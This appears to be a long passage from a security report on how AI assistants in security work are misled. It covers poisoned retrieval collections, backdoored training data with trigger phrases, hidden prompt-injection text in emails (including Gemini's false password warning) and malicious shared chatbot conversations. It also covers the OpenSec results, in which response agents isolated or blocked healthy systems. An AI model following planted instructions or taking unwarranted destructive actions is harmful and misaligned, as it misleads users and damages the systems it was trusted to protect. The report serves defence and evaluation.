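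Telling the model to ignore the text is easier than removing it, but less reliable. The instruction worked in all 12 cases where Copilot had approved a change or given mixed advice. In the earlier test, Claude Code had missed 16 harmful changes. It caught 11 of them when the description was removed, and four of the other five when it was also told to ignore the commit message and comments. Some of those reviews still referred to the text they were meant to ignore.

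Shahriar and colleagues got worse results with the same idea. They forged a respected author's name, a reassuring description and a list of passed scans, then counted how many previously flagged vulnerabilities each model now called safe. Their stronger instruction named the untrusted text and warned that the contributor might have written it.

| Model | Forged text alone | With the stronger instruction |
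|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 25% |

The instruction helped GPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more vulnerabilities with it than without it. These percentages measure how many verdicts changed. Some of the original verdicts were probably right for the wrong reason, so the loss of real findings may be smaller than the percentages indicate.

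Liu and Gao found that their best instruction stopped helping when they tried it on new code. Checking each of the tool's claims in a separate request worked better, raising one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

A project could remove the contributor's text for a security review and keep it for an ordinary review of whether the change works as intended. The number of false alarms this would add is unknown, because all 33 changes in the pull-request experiment were harmful.

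### Scanners that do not read prose

A conventional code scanner applies fixed rules to a program's structure, for example by tracing whether a visitor's input reaches a database command unchecked. It normally discards comments and never receives the pull request's description, so persuasive text in either place doesn't change its findings.

This protects a project only against flaws that the scanner's rules cover. Liu and Gao note that scanners miss many real bugs and that developers often ignore them because of false alarms. A scanner may have no rule for a missing check that matters only in one program. Many scanners also skip lines marked with special comments, so a project should not let an outside contributor add these comments unnoticed.

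A scanner's result is also unreliable if it reaches the model through the contributor, who can fake it. Shahriar and colleagues' attack included a commit message listing scans that had supposedly found nothing. This false list alone made Llama 3.3 miss 67% of previously flagged vulnerabilities and GPT 5.2 miss 10%. Review software can prevent this by fetching results directly from the scanner and ignoring any that the contributor reports.

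Even genuine scanner results can be wrongly dismissed if a project uses a model to filter out false alarms. In the invoice example, the scanner may correctly flag the deleted check, but the model may then read the contributor's description and dismiss the alarm. If a person has to approve every dismissal of a serious alarm, the contributor can't get one dismissed just by misleading the model.

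## False threat reports in the sources an assistant consults

In the attacks described so far, the misleading text is in the log entry, file or code change that the model has to judge. An attacker can also plant text in the threat intelligence an assistant consults, weeks before anyone asks about an incident. That text can mislead every team whose assistant fetches it, including teams the attacker doesn't know about.

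### How an assistant looks up an address

Suppose an analyst notices a computer connecting to an unfamiliar address and asks the assistant, "Is this address malicious, and what should we block?" The model's training data is probably too old to help, but with retrieval-augmented generation, the assistant can search a collection that might include threat reports, vulnerability records and the team's own runbooks (step-by-step instructions for handling incidents).

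A program called a retriever searches the documents. In the most common design, vector search, it converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some systems combine this with a keyword search. The model receives the question and only the top few documents.

A planted document works only if the retriever selects it and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out these two conditions formally. They can conflict, since a document that only repeated the question would be easy to retrieve but would contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to supply the false answer.

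Both conditions are probably easier to meet for a new address than for a famous person or company. Few genuine documents mention an address that an attacker started using yesterday, so a false report about it competes with few other documents in the search, and little of the text the model receives will contradict it.

### Fake reports that practitioners believed

False threat reports were a concern before security teams had AI assistants, because other software already collected reports automatically from blogs and social media. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposed a reputation engine to check for fake or contradictory reports.

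Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, tested whether a language model could write convincing fakes. They further trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Given the first sentence of a genuine text, the model wrote a false continuation. One continuation placed APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, in Moscow.

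Ten practitioners, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes. They judged 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74%) to be true. Overall, they were right 47.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which does not match its counts.

The researchers did not let the practitioners look anything up, and a quick search would have exposed the claim about APT41. The experiment therefore shows that experts can't recognise a fake by its style, but gives little evidence of how many fakes would get past ordinary checking. The fakes that the practitioners caught had more language errors, which newer models rarely make. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, still cites this test of ten people as evidence of the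 danger.

Ranade and colleagues also gave a fake text to software that builds a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The text was about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers broke into many organisations through a network monitoring product. It falsely claimed that the attack involved clicking an icon. The software recorded this as one of the campaign's techniques, so a search for campaigns that used it returned SolarWinds. The original sentence was clumsy enough to make a careful reader suspicious, but the graph did not preserve its wording.

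### A few texts among millions

Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker can control a model's answer by planting only a few texts. To one collection they tested, which held 2,681,468 genuine texts, they added five of their own for each question they targeted. The questions came from a standard general-knowledge set, and the model gave the false answer 97% of the time. In this version of the attack, they assumed that the attacker could not read the collection or send test questions to the retriever or the model.

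The size of a collection, even 2.7 million texts, gives little protection when the model reads only the top few results. If the retriever fetches five texts, five planted ones can fill every place. Each set of five controlled the answer to only one question, however, so an attacker has to predict what people will ask. This is a real restriction for general knowledge but a weaker one in security, because an attacker knows which addresses and malware a future victim is likely to ask about.

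Later attacks used even fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one per question and reported better results than earlier attacks. *DenialRAG* (2026) also uses a single document, which could enter through routes such as company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from other organisations. Attackers can poison a collection without breaking into the database. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that they often do so passively, which could mean publishing the text where the collection's owner will gather it.

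### A false account of a new vulnerability

General-knowledge questions are a poor guide to security advice because a model giving that advice may also have code or logs to check a claim against. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested AI agents with a collection of 8,651 security write-ups. The agents looked for ways to exploit vulnerabilities and did not advise a SOC, but defenders need the same information because how easily someone can exploit a flaw helps determine how soon to patch it.

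For each of 11 real vulnerabilities, the researchers wrote one account of a made-up protection that supposedly blocked the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the claim for all three older, well-documented vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component. It accepted the claim for seven of the eight vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the claim for the eighth, in the database software Redis, because it had detailed knowledge of how that part of Redis works. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

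Park and colleagues attribute this to the evidence the model has for refuting a claim. If the claim is about code it has been given, the model can read the code. Otherwise, it may recall enough about the software to reject the claim. When it has neither, it tends to accept what it has retrieved. None of the agents tried to find out more, for example by checking the exact software version or running a test.

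The explanation is plausible, but the researchers assigned vulnerabilities to these categories partly according to whether the model had accepted the claim, so the good fit is not independent evidence. The contrast between old and recent vulnerabilities is better supported, although it rests on only 11 cases. It is also a problem for defenders, who need outside reports on newly announced flaws but can usually manage without them on older ones.

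In a separate test on five puzzles from a hacking-practice site, Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not, and its acceptance of the false claims fell from 100% to about zero. But the agent had source code or other material to rely on in those puzzles. With a new flaw in a commercial product, the same instruction might make an assistant more cautious without helping it decide whether to recommend patching immediately.

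Writing each false account took 30 to 60 minutes. In some tests, the researchers also removed correct accounts from the collection so that they would not compete with the false one. This makes the attack look stronger than it would be in a collection with plenty of correct accounts, but it reasonably represents the first hours after an announcement, when there may be no correct account to find.

### Getting past the search

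In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) focused on the retriever, which searched 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for security professionals. Each attack used two planted documents, one mostly legitimate and one with harmful instructions, such as switching off login checks during an emergency. Vector search placed both in its top five results in 19 of 50 attacks. Adding keyword search reduced this to none, because software had tuned the documents to match the question's meaning, and they shared too few of its exact words.

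Thornton then tuned the documents for both kinds of search. The table shows how often the retriever selected both documents, and how often the attack also stayed hidden, meaning the documents seldom appeared in harmless searches.

| Attack | Search | Collection | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for meaning | Vector | 67,941 posts | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned for meaning | Vector and keyword | 67,941 posts | 0% | 0% |
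| Tuned for meaning and keywords | Vector and keyword | 2,000 posts | 100% | 20% to 44% |

Thornton compares the 38% with the 20% to 44% and concludes that combined search still makes attacks considerably harder. But those figures measure different things. On each measure, the adapted attack did better against combined search than the original did against vector search. The adapted attack also competed with far fewer genuine posts, so the table can't show how well combined search would resist attacks in a full collection. Combined search would probably help least with a question about an address, since any report on that address, true or false, contains the exact term the analyst typed.

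When both documents were in the model's context, the attack succeeded in 46.7% of 15 scenarios for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. Thornton counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the planted instructions. A safety check of the same Claude answers by another model flagged violations in only 6.7% of them, so some answers counted as successes may have mentioned the instructions without recommending them. The test questions, such as how to bypass a company's login system, were also ones a SOC analyst would rarely ask.

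The study's closest test to one on internal runbooks used 156,777 technical documents from a large network security vendor. Planted documents written for other collections were not retrieved in any of three attempts. When Thornton tailored them to this collection, using the same software that converted its documents into numbers, they ranked first or second all three times. An outsider might not know which software a company uses, but an employee or a former supplier could. This test measured only whether the planted documents were retrieved.

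### Vaguer advice from a collection the defender controls

Corrupting a team's reference material does not always reverse the advice. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) tested a system that protects networks of connected devices such as cameras and sensors. A conventional program identifies the type of attack, the system fetches a description of it, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking explains the traffic and recommends a response.

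The researchers swapped words in the descriptions until a small classifier labeled each attack as a different one, then replaced the originals with the altered versions. They changed only five words, including "ports" to "interfaces", in the description of a port scan, in which an attacker checks which of a device's numbered entry points are open. The model still recommended firewall rules and other sensible measures, but no longer suggested a tool made specifically to detect port scans.

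The researchers scored the advice themselves on a ten-point scale, and their average score fell from 9.73 to 8.69 on one dataset and from 9.67 to 8.43 on another. Eight language models also scored the advice and recorded smaller drops. An attacker would need permission to edit the collection, which seems like a lot of access to need for only slightly vaguer advice. Someone with that access could write a plainly false instruction instead, but this experiment does not show whether the model would have followed it.

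Much larger effects appear in a self-published test called RedSOC. In *I found 100% prompt injection success rate against AI SOC assistants*, Yeduguru reports that planting five documents among thousands corrupted the advice of an assistant running Llama 3.2 in 80% of cases. The test had 15 scenarios across three kinds of attack, so if Yeduguru divided them evenly, 80% means four out of five.

Yeduguru also reports that a detection system caught all 15 attacks, but gives no figure for false alarms. One part of the system flags any document whose source is not on an approved list, and that check alone caught every planted document. The list would not help in the situation the post warns about, where the attacker contributes to a public feed that the team already trusts.

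### Poisoning the model's training data instead

An attacker could also try to get false text into the data on which a company trains a model. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published the largest such experiment up to then in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

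The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

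The attack made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. In smaller experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. None of these tests produced false security advice, so a SOC cannot infer from the figure of 250 how many documents it would take to make a model describe a hostile address as safe.

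Retrieval poisoning is also more practical than training-data poisoning for giving false advice about a current attack. A planted report can take effect as soon as the collection includes it, and the team can end the effect by deleting it. Text in training data has no effect until someone trains and releases a model, and by then the attacker may have abandoned the address. A team can't remove the effect of poisoned training data by cleaning up its own documents, though. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching effect, but normally only the model's developer can do that.

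### One report and two wrong decisions

Suppose a retailer's tills send card payments to a payment company's server. An attacker who wants to disrupt the retailer publishes a blog post about a real ransomware group. The attacker copies three addresses from a genuine report, then adds the payment server's address and labels it as the group's control server. A community feed that collects addresses from blogs copies all four, and the retailer's assistant uses both the blog and the feed as sources.

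A few days later, an analyst investigating a possible ransomware infection sees a till contacting the fourth address every few minutes. The analyst asks the assistant whether the address is malicious and what to block. The retriever selects the blog post because it contains the address and discusses ransomware, which meets the first condition. The payment company has never published a page saying its server is harmless, so nothing the model reads contradicts the post. The regular connections also seem to support the post, because infected computers often contact a control server at regular intervals.

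The assistant recommends blocking all four addresses and cites the post. If the analyst checks only one or two, those are likely to be among the three that are malicious. The team blocks the addresses, and the shops can no longer take card payments.

The attacker could use a different post to get the team to trust a hostile address. The post would say that the attacker's own server belongs to a software update service and that some security companies listed it as malicious by mistake. In Park and colleagues' tests, false write-ups were more effective when they acknowledged the correct explanation before arguing against it. If the post did this, the model could take a genuine warning about the server as an example of the mistake the post describes, and so as support for the false story. Ranade and colleagues suggested that attackers could swap addresses in fake reports to make a system treat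 them as harmless, but left this for later work.

The retailer would probably discover the first mistake within minutes, when customers complained, and could lift the block. Trusting the hostile server would cause no such disruption. The analyst would close the alert, and the assistant could use the same post to reassure the next analyst who asked.

### When several feeds agree

Acting only when several sources agree is a good precaution against independent mistakes. If each of three feeds had a 5% chance of wrongly listing a given address, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of all three being wrong would be 0.0125%. If the second and third feeds copied the first, the chance would still be 5%. In the retailer's case, the blog and the community feed agree, but the feed's only evidence is the blog.

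Security products have repeated one another's errors in this way. Ranade and colleagues describe a case, documented by McAfee's threat research team, in which an attacker altered copies of a ransomware sample and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Several intrusion detection systems that used VirusTotal data then classified the altered files as that ransomware. A team comparing those systems would have found that they agreed, even though they all relied on the same source.

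An attacker can also create agreement among sources directly. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question, all supporting the same false answer, so a rule that followed the majority of retrieved documents could also have chosen that answer. Park and colleagues found that retrieving several sources substantially reduced the acceptance of false claims when the collection contained a correct account, but did not help when it contained none. They also warn that an attacker could publish several consistent false accounts in different places, but did not test this.

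Counting copied reports separately is the same error as counting one planted string in a program several times, but it is harder to correct. A team that runs its own analysis tools can record which part of a file each finding came from. Feeds may not list the original source of an address, and a copy may have a later date and different wording. Models can also be poor at discounting such copies, as Metales and colleagues found with news reports.

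A second source adds support if it has its own evidence, such as a malware sample that its researchers ran and saw connect to the address. If it gives only the address and a label, the team can't tell whether it confirms the first report or copies it. Checking the original advisory would settle some cases, but in the retailer's case the original is the attacker's blog post. The retailer's own list of suppliers would be a better check there, because an outside attacker can't edit it by publishing a report.

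## False security warnings in email summaries and shared chats

Employees outside the security team also rely on AI products, for instance to summarise an email or explain how to free up disk space. An attacker who can plant false advice in the output of these products may get an employee to hand over a password or install malware. The SOC often finds out only afterwards, when an alert fires or the employee reports something wrong.

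### A false warning in a Gmail summary

Gmail users on Google's Workspace service can press a button to have Gemini, Google's AI model, summarise an email. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how a researcher made Gemini add a false security warning to the summary. The researcher reported the flaw to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for finding weaknesses in AI products, and 0DIN disclosed it on 10 July 2025.

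The researcher put an instruction in the email's HTML, the code that controls its layout, and hid it by making the text white and setting the font size to zero. Someone who opened the email saw ordinary text and a blank space. Gemini received the HTML, including the instruction, which told it to end its summary with a warning that the reader's Gmail password had been compromised. The warning appeared below the summary with a phone number to call and a reference number. This is indirect prompt injection, but the target of the false advice is an ordinary employee.

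The warning would be more convincing than the same words in a phishing email, because it appears inside Google's own product, is about a Google account and has no suspicious sender to check. The email also needed no link or attachment, so a conventional filter had little to examine. 0DIN still rated the risk moderate, because the recipient has to ask for a summary and then act on it.

The hidden instruction was inside a tag that made it look like an administrator's order, and Figueroa says Gemini gave it higher priority for that reason. He doesn't report testing the instruction without the tag, or how many attempts succeeded, so the demonstration shows only that the attack could work.

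TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reports that Google said it had seen no evidence of real attackers using the technique. A company spokesperson said in IT Brew's *In summary researcher demos prompt injection attack on Gemini* (2025) that Google was constantly strengthening its defences by attacking its own models and training them to resist. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google had also updated the models to recognise such prompts and block phishing links. Blocking links would not have removed this warning, which gave a phone number. The countermeasures Google published after researchers reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 had not stopped this one.

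### Summaries that contradict the visible email

Changed facts are harder to notice than a false password warning, which may look out of place in the summary of an email about something else. Gibney tested such changes for the security company Forcepoint in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, using an email summariser he built for Microsoft Outlook with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. He sent two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One contained 472 hidden characters, nearly half of the text the model received. The hidden text included a false invoice amount and date and an instruction not to mention the change.

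All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false date and an amount more than five times the real one. They also left out a deadline and a person's name that appeared in all ten summaries of the clean email. None contained both the true and the false figures, so readers would not have seen a contradiction between them.

Gibney's attack succeeded in all ten runs, but these were close to repeats of one run because he set the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary by chance, to zero. He also deliberately left out every recommended safeguard, and says this is the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The result therefore doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against commercial products.

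The attack may also be less useful than it looks, because an attacker who writes the whole email could put the false amount in the visible text. Hiding it helps mainly when a colleague or a filter checks the visible version and the person who pays reads only the summary. Hiding a link is more clearly useful, because it can get past scanners that check links when an email arrives. Immersive's *Weaponizing LLMs* (2025) demonstrated this in July 2025, using hidden text to make an assistant reconstruct a malicious link and show it to the reader.

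Figueroa and Gibney both recommend removing invisible text before the model reads the email. That should have stopped both of their attacks without having to recognise the hidden text as an instruction. Figueroa also suggests scanning summaries for phone numbers, links and urgent security language. This would have caught the false Gmail warning but not Gibney's invoice. It would also flag many harmless summaries, because genuine emails often contain phone numbers.

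### Hidden text aimed at email filters

An attacker can instead try to make the email filter misclassify a malicious message as safe. If this works, the employee receives an ordinary phishing email that a security product appears to have approved.

Attackers were already hiding email text from readers before filters used language models. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes a fake PayPal email with a harmless sentence hidden in its code, and a phishing email whose hidden text confused the software that identified the email's language. Spammers call this hidden text "salt", and the newer examples use it against AI filters.

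*Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, by Bertiger and Wescott, describes the two Sublime Security examples mentioned at the start in more detail. The Adidas newsletter was in a fake notice about expiring cloud storage. The attacker had copied it from a public archive of marketing emails, hoping that text that had already got past spam filters would help the phishing email get past them too. The other email posed as a message about health insurance and contained a few paragraphs from a romance novel, in letters almost the same colour as the background. IT Brew incorrectly described this text as the whole book.

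Sublime's AI analyst flagged both emails, and in the second case it counted the irrelevant story against the email as an evasion technique. The filter could still detect other warning signs, such as suspicious links and a first-time sender. Bertiger and Wescott think enough hidden text could change a verdict when those other signs are weak.

Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had not seen the trick work. This is the best first-hand evidence available, but Sublime sells the filter and mostly sees the emails the filter catches. Sublime would learn of an email that fooled the filter only if a recipient reported it or a later check found it.

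The technique is common. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks with such text between April and July 2026. Barracuda counted only attacks it detected, so the figure doesn't measure how often they succeed. It also doesn't show how many of the attackers meant to target AI, since the same padding can confuse older filters.

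Microsoft (2026) got false matches when it searched emails for instructions written in invisible characters, which a model can read but a person can't. The first version of its search rule matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because computers store those flags with the same characters. After Microsoft refined the rule, the number of matches jumped on 9 February 2026. These emails were finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past ordinary filters and contained no instructions for a model.

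Emails with text written for an AI reader are much rarer. Sublime says recognisable commands make up under 1% of the prompt injection it sees. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a real password-stealing campaign. The emails contained a phishing message, a long blank space, text that looked like data from a web browser, and then sentences in the voice of an AI assistant. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted a scanner to treat the added text as its own context and overlook the phishing message. Sublime also flagged these emails.

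Their reading is plausible but not certain. The text contains no instruction to call the email harmless, and it breaks off mid-sentence, so it could be left over from an AI tool that the attacker used to write the email. The text was small and grey but still visible, so a safeguard that removes only invisible text might not have removed it.

### Shared conversations as false support pages

ChatGPT, Grok and Claude let users publish a conversation at a web address that anyone can open. Attackers have used this feature to publish malicious instructions on the chatbot companies' own websites, whose addresses readers trust. Attackers don't need to compromise the reader's assistant, and the reader may not have used one at all.

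Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces one infection. On 5 December 2025, the security company investigated an alert about data leaving a customer's Mac. The user had searched Google for how to clear disk space and opened a shared ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results. The conversation contained neat, numbered steps, assurances that they were safe, and a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac program that runs typed commands. Huntress' analysts had expected a phishing link or a fake installer but found neither.

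The pasted command downloaded a script that asked for the Mac's password, checked it silently and used it to gain full control. It then installed AMOS, malware that steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. Gatekeeper, Apple's check on downloaded programs, gave no warning because it doesn't inspect commands pasted into Terminal.

Huntress found the same advice in a shared Grok conversation and similar results when it reworded the search. Only the ChatGPT page led to the infection it investigated. Huntress writes that the ChatGPT and Grok results appeared above the ordinary ones, but also that they came up through ordinary search, so it's unclear whether the attackers paid for them.

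Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a second campaign, in which the attackers paid for advertising. People who searched for ChatGPT's new web browser, Atlas, saw an advertisement that led to a shared ChatGPT conversation made to look like an installation guide. The attackers had steered ChatGPT into writing the guide and then removed the earlier part of the conversation. A line above the guide still identified the page as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous person. A careful reader could have noticed this line, but it didn't explain why instructions from a shared conversation could be dangerous.

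In May 2026, attackers used the same method with Claude. Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at Trendyol, reported on 10 May that an advertisement for "Claude download Mac" led to a shared conversation posing as Apple Support. According to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026), the news site BleepingComputer found a second such conversation the same day. Both included instructions to paste a command that installed versions of MacSync, malware that steals much the same data as AMOS.

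Moonlock, which sells security software for Macs, tried to make such a page itself. It opened a Claude account under the name "Apple Support" without an identity check and asked Claude to copy out the attackers' instructions. Claude added a scam warning at the end, but Moonlock could still publish the conversation. The attackers' version had no warning, and Moonlock thinks the attackers had asked Claude to memorise the text and repeat it exactly when given a certain phrase.

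The most detailed investigation is Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, which covers 8 April to 14 June 2026. At first the attackers advertised fake download pages, which they hosted on a free service and kept replacing. On 6 May they began advertising shared Claude conversations, and from 21 May all the activity Trend Micro saw used these conversations.

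Trend Micro refers to more than 2,000 victims, but its figures measure traffic. The six waves it describes total 2,530 hits, 626 of them on shared Claude conversations. A hit doesn't mean that anyone pasted the command, so the number of infections is unknown and could be far smaller.

Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations after Trend Micro reported them, and said it was adding further protections. Attackers were still using the method in July, after the period Trend Micro studied. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes a customer who searched for how to install Claude on a Mac, clicked an advertisement and followed a shared conversation from "Apple Support".

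### A fake outage notice on ChatGPT's website

Another campaign made a shared ChatGPT page look like a service notice rather than a conversation. The attackers wrote that heavy traffic had made the ChatGPT website unavailable and offered a desktop app instead. They did not break into OpenAI's systems. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* reports that the security company Push Security disclosed the campaign on 29 May 2026.

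The advertisement linked to the notice at a genuine ChatGPT address, so a user who checked the address before clicking would see nothing wrong, as a researcher points out in Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026). The download button, however, led to an imitation of OpenAI's download page at a different address, so checking again at that point could have exposed the fraud.

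Malwarebytes' *Fake ChatGPT download site infects Windows and Mac users with malware* (2026) found password-stealing malware for Windows and Mac on the imitation ChatGPT site. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, warns that the site showed harmless content to security tools and the malicious version only to its intended victims. Automatic scanning might therefore have missed the malware.

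### Where an ordinary control could have helped

The cases need different controls because the attackers deceived different readers.

| Case | Who or what the attacker tried to deceive | What the person was told to do | Ordinary control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini summary (demonstration) | The model, then the employee | Call a number about a stolen password | Remove invisible text; check account warnings in the account itself |
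| Hidden text in phishing emails | The filter, then the employee | Follow a link, in some cases to a page that steals passwords | Check the sender and the link separately |
| Shared conversations | The employee | Paste a command into Terminal and enter the Mac's password | Install software only from approved sources; monitor what pasted commands do |
| Fake outage notice | The employee | Download an app | Check the download site's address; allow only approved apps |

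Better protection against prompt injection would not have prevented the shared-chat infections, because the attack didn't depend on a model making an error when the victim opened the page. Asking an assistant about the instructions might have helped. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow those in the fake Atlas guide, it answered that they were unsafe. This was a single test, but an employee can easily run the same check, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't contain the attacker's assurances.

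Blocking known malicious websites does little at the first step, since few companies that use ChatGPT or Claude will block the whole site. Removing the advertisements helps only until new ones appear. Google told 404 Media that it had taken down one malicious Claude-themed advertisement and suspended the advertiser's account (*A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*). In the last wave, Trend Micro found 33 new Google advertising campaigns leading to shared Claude conversations.

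The trusted address helps only the page with the instructions avoid detection. Once the user runs the command, the computer contacts the attacker's server and behaves in ways that security software can detect. Trend Micro therefore goes too far in concluding that defenders have no automated controls left and must rely on the user's vigilance. Its own recommendations include monitoring for unexpected commands after web browsing.

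Looking for known copies of the malware is less useful, because the script that starts a MacSync infection changes from victim to victim. Microsoft's *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026) found that the attackers' web addresses changed too, but the malware's requests to them kept a recognisable form. Huntress recommends watching for scripts that ask for a user's password or test it in the background. An alert at that moment could let a SOC isolate the Mac before much data leaves it, whereas the December alert came when the theft was already under way.

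Rules about software can stop an attack earlier, but they are hardest to apply to the developers these campaigns targeted, who often have a legitimate reason to paste commands into Terminal. Fake pages for AI developer tools drew 82.8% of the traffic Trend Micro counted. A company could give developers an approved way to install these tools so that they don't need to search for one.

The SOC has to investigate an infection that began with a genuine website and a command the user chose to run. Huntress' customer in July made this harder by shutting down the Mac after noticing suspicious activity, which can destroy evidence held in memory. The analysts recovered the first part of the malware by imitating an infected Mac and requesting it from the attacker's server. The company can reset passwords and end stolen login sessions, but nobody can reset a cryptocurrency wallet's recovery phrase,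 and MacSync replaces wallet apps with copies that ask for it.

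## Response agents that shut down healthy systems

Isolating a compromised computer quickly can stop a theft, so some SOCs let a response agent do it without waiting for an analyst. An attacker can exploit this by planting evidence that makes a healthy system look compromised. The agent could then cause an outage by isolating a working server, blocking a domain the business needs or resetting valid accounts.

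Some of the earlier demonstrations went as far as producing false accusations against healthy systems. LevelBlue used a planted username to blame a payroll computer for another machine's failed login. In his Black Hat talk, Nakajima demonstrated planted instructions for an assistant to report Microsoft Edge's ordinary update task as suspicious. An analyst who believed either claim would lose some time, but a response agent might disconnect the payroll computer on payday or delete the task that keeps the browser up to date.

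### How readily agents act

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested what models do when they can contain an attack, meaning stop it from spreading. OpenSec simulates a company under attack, with one model playing the attacker. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to a second computer, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. Fixed rules limit the attacker's choices, and the attack continues until the defender contains it.

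The model under test plays the defender and has 15 steps and seven tools. Three tools fetch logs, emails and alerts, three isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account, and one submits a report. Barnes scored only the actions a model took, so a model that merely wrote that a server should be isolated got no credit for containment.

Each model went through 40 simulated incidents, called episodes. The paper covers four models, and Barnes added four more in a 2026 post, *frontier security agents lack restraint*.

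| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions taken after fetching trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
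| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 10.6 |

GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 episodes and took at least one wrong action in 33 of them (82.5%). Barnes calls this a false positive rate, which is easy to misread because the term usually means the share of harmless items that a system wrongly flags. Roughly 30% of the model's individual actions were wrong, or about 43 wrong actions for every 100 right ones.

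Every episode contained a real attack that the defender was supposed to act on, so the post's opening is mistaken when it says the models acted in 45% to 97.5% of episodes they should have left alone. The models found the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against something healthy as well.

With only 40 episodes per model, small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.2's true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 91%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 31% to 60%. The gap between those two is probably real, but the gap between DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be due to chance.

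Sonnet 4.6 fetched trusted evidence before 72% of its actions, more often than any other model, but still took a wrong action in 37 of 40 episodes. The 72% counts every action for which the model first looked up trusted evidence about the target, whether or not that evidence justified the action. Requiring an agent to check trusted evidence before it acts would therefore not be enough to prevent wrong actions.

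### Overeager agents and planted text

An agent might isolate a healthy server because it acts too readily on any alert, or because planted text persuaded it. The OpenSec data can't show which of these caused the wrong actions, because every scenario contained planted text. Santos-Grueiro's experiments also included clean versions for comparison. Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment*, a catalogue entry based on the OpenSec paper, nevertheless attributes the wrong actions to planted text.

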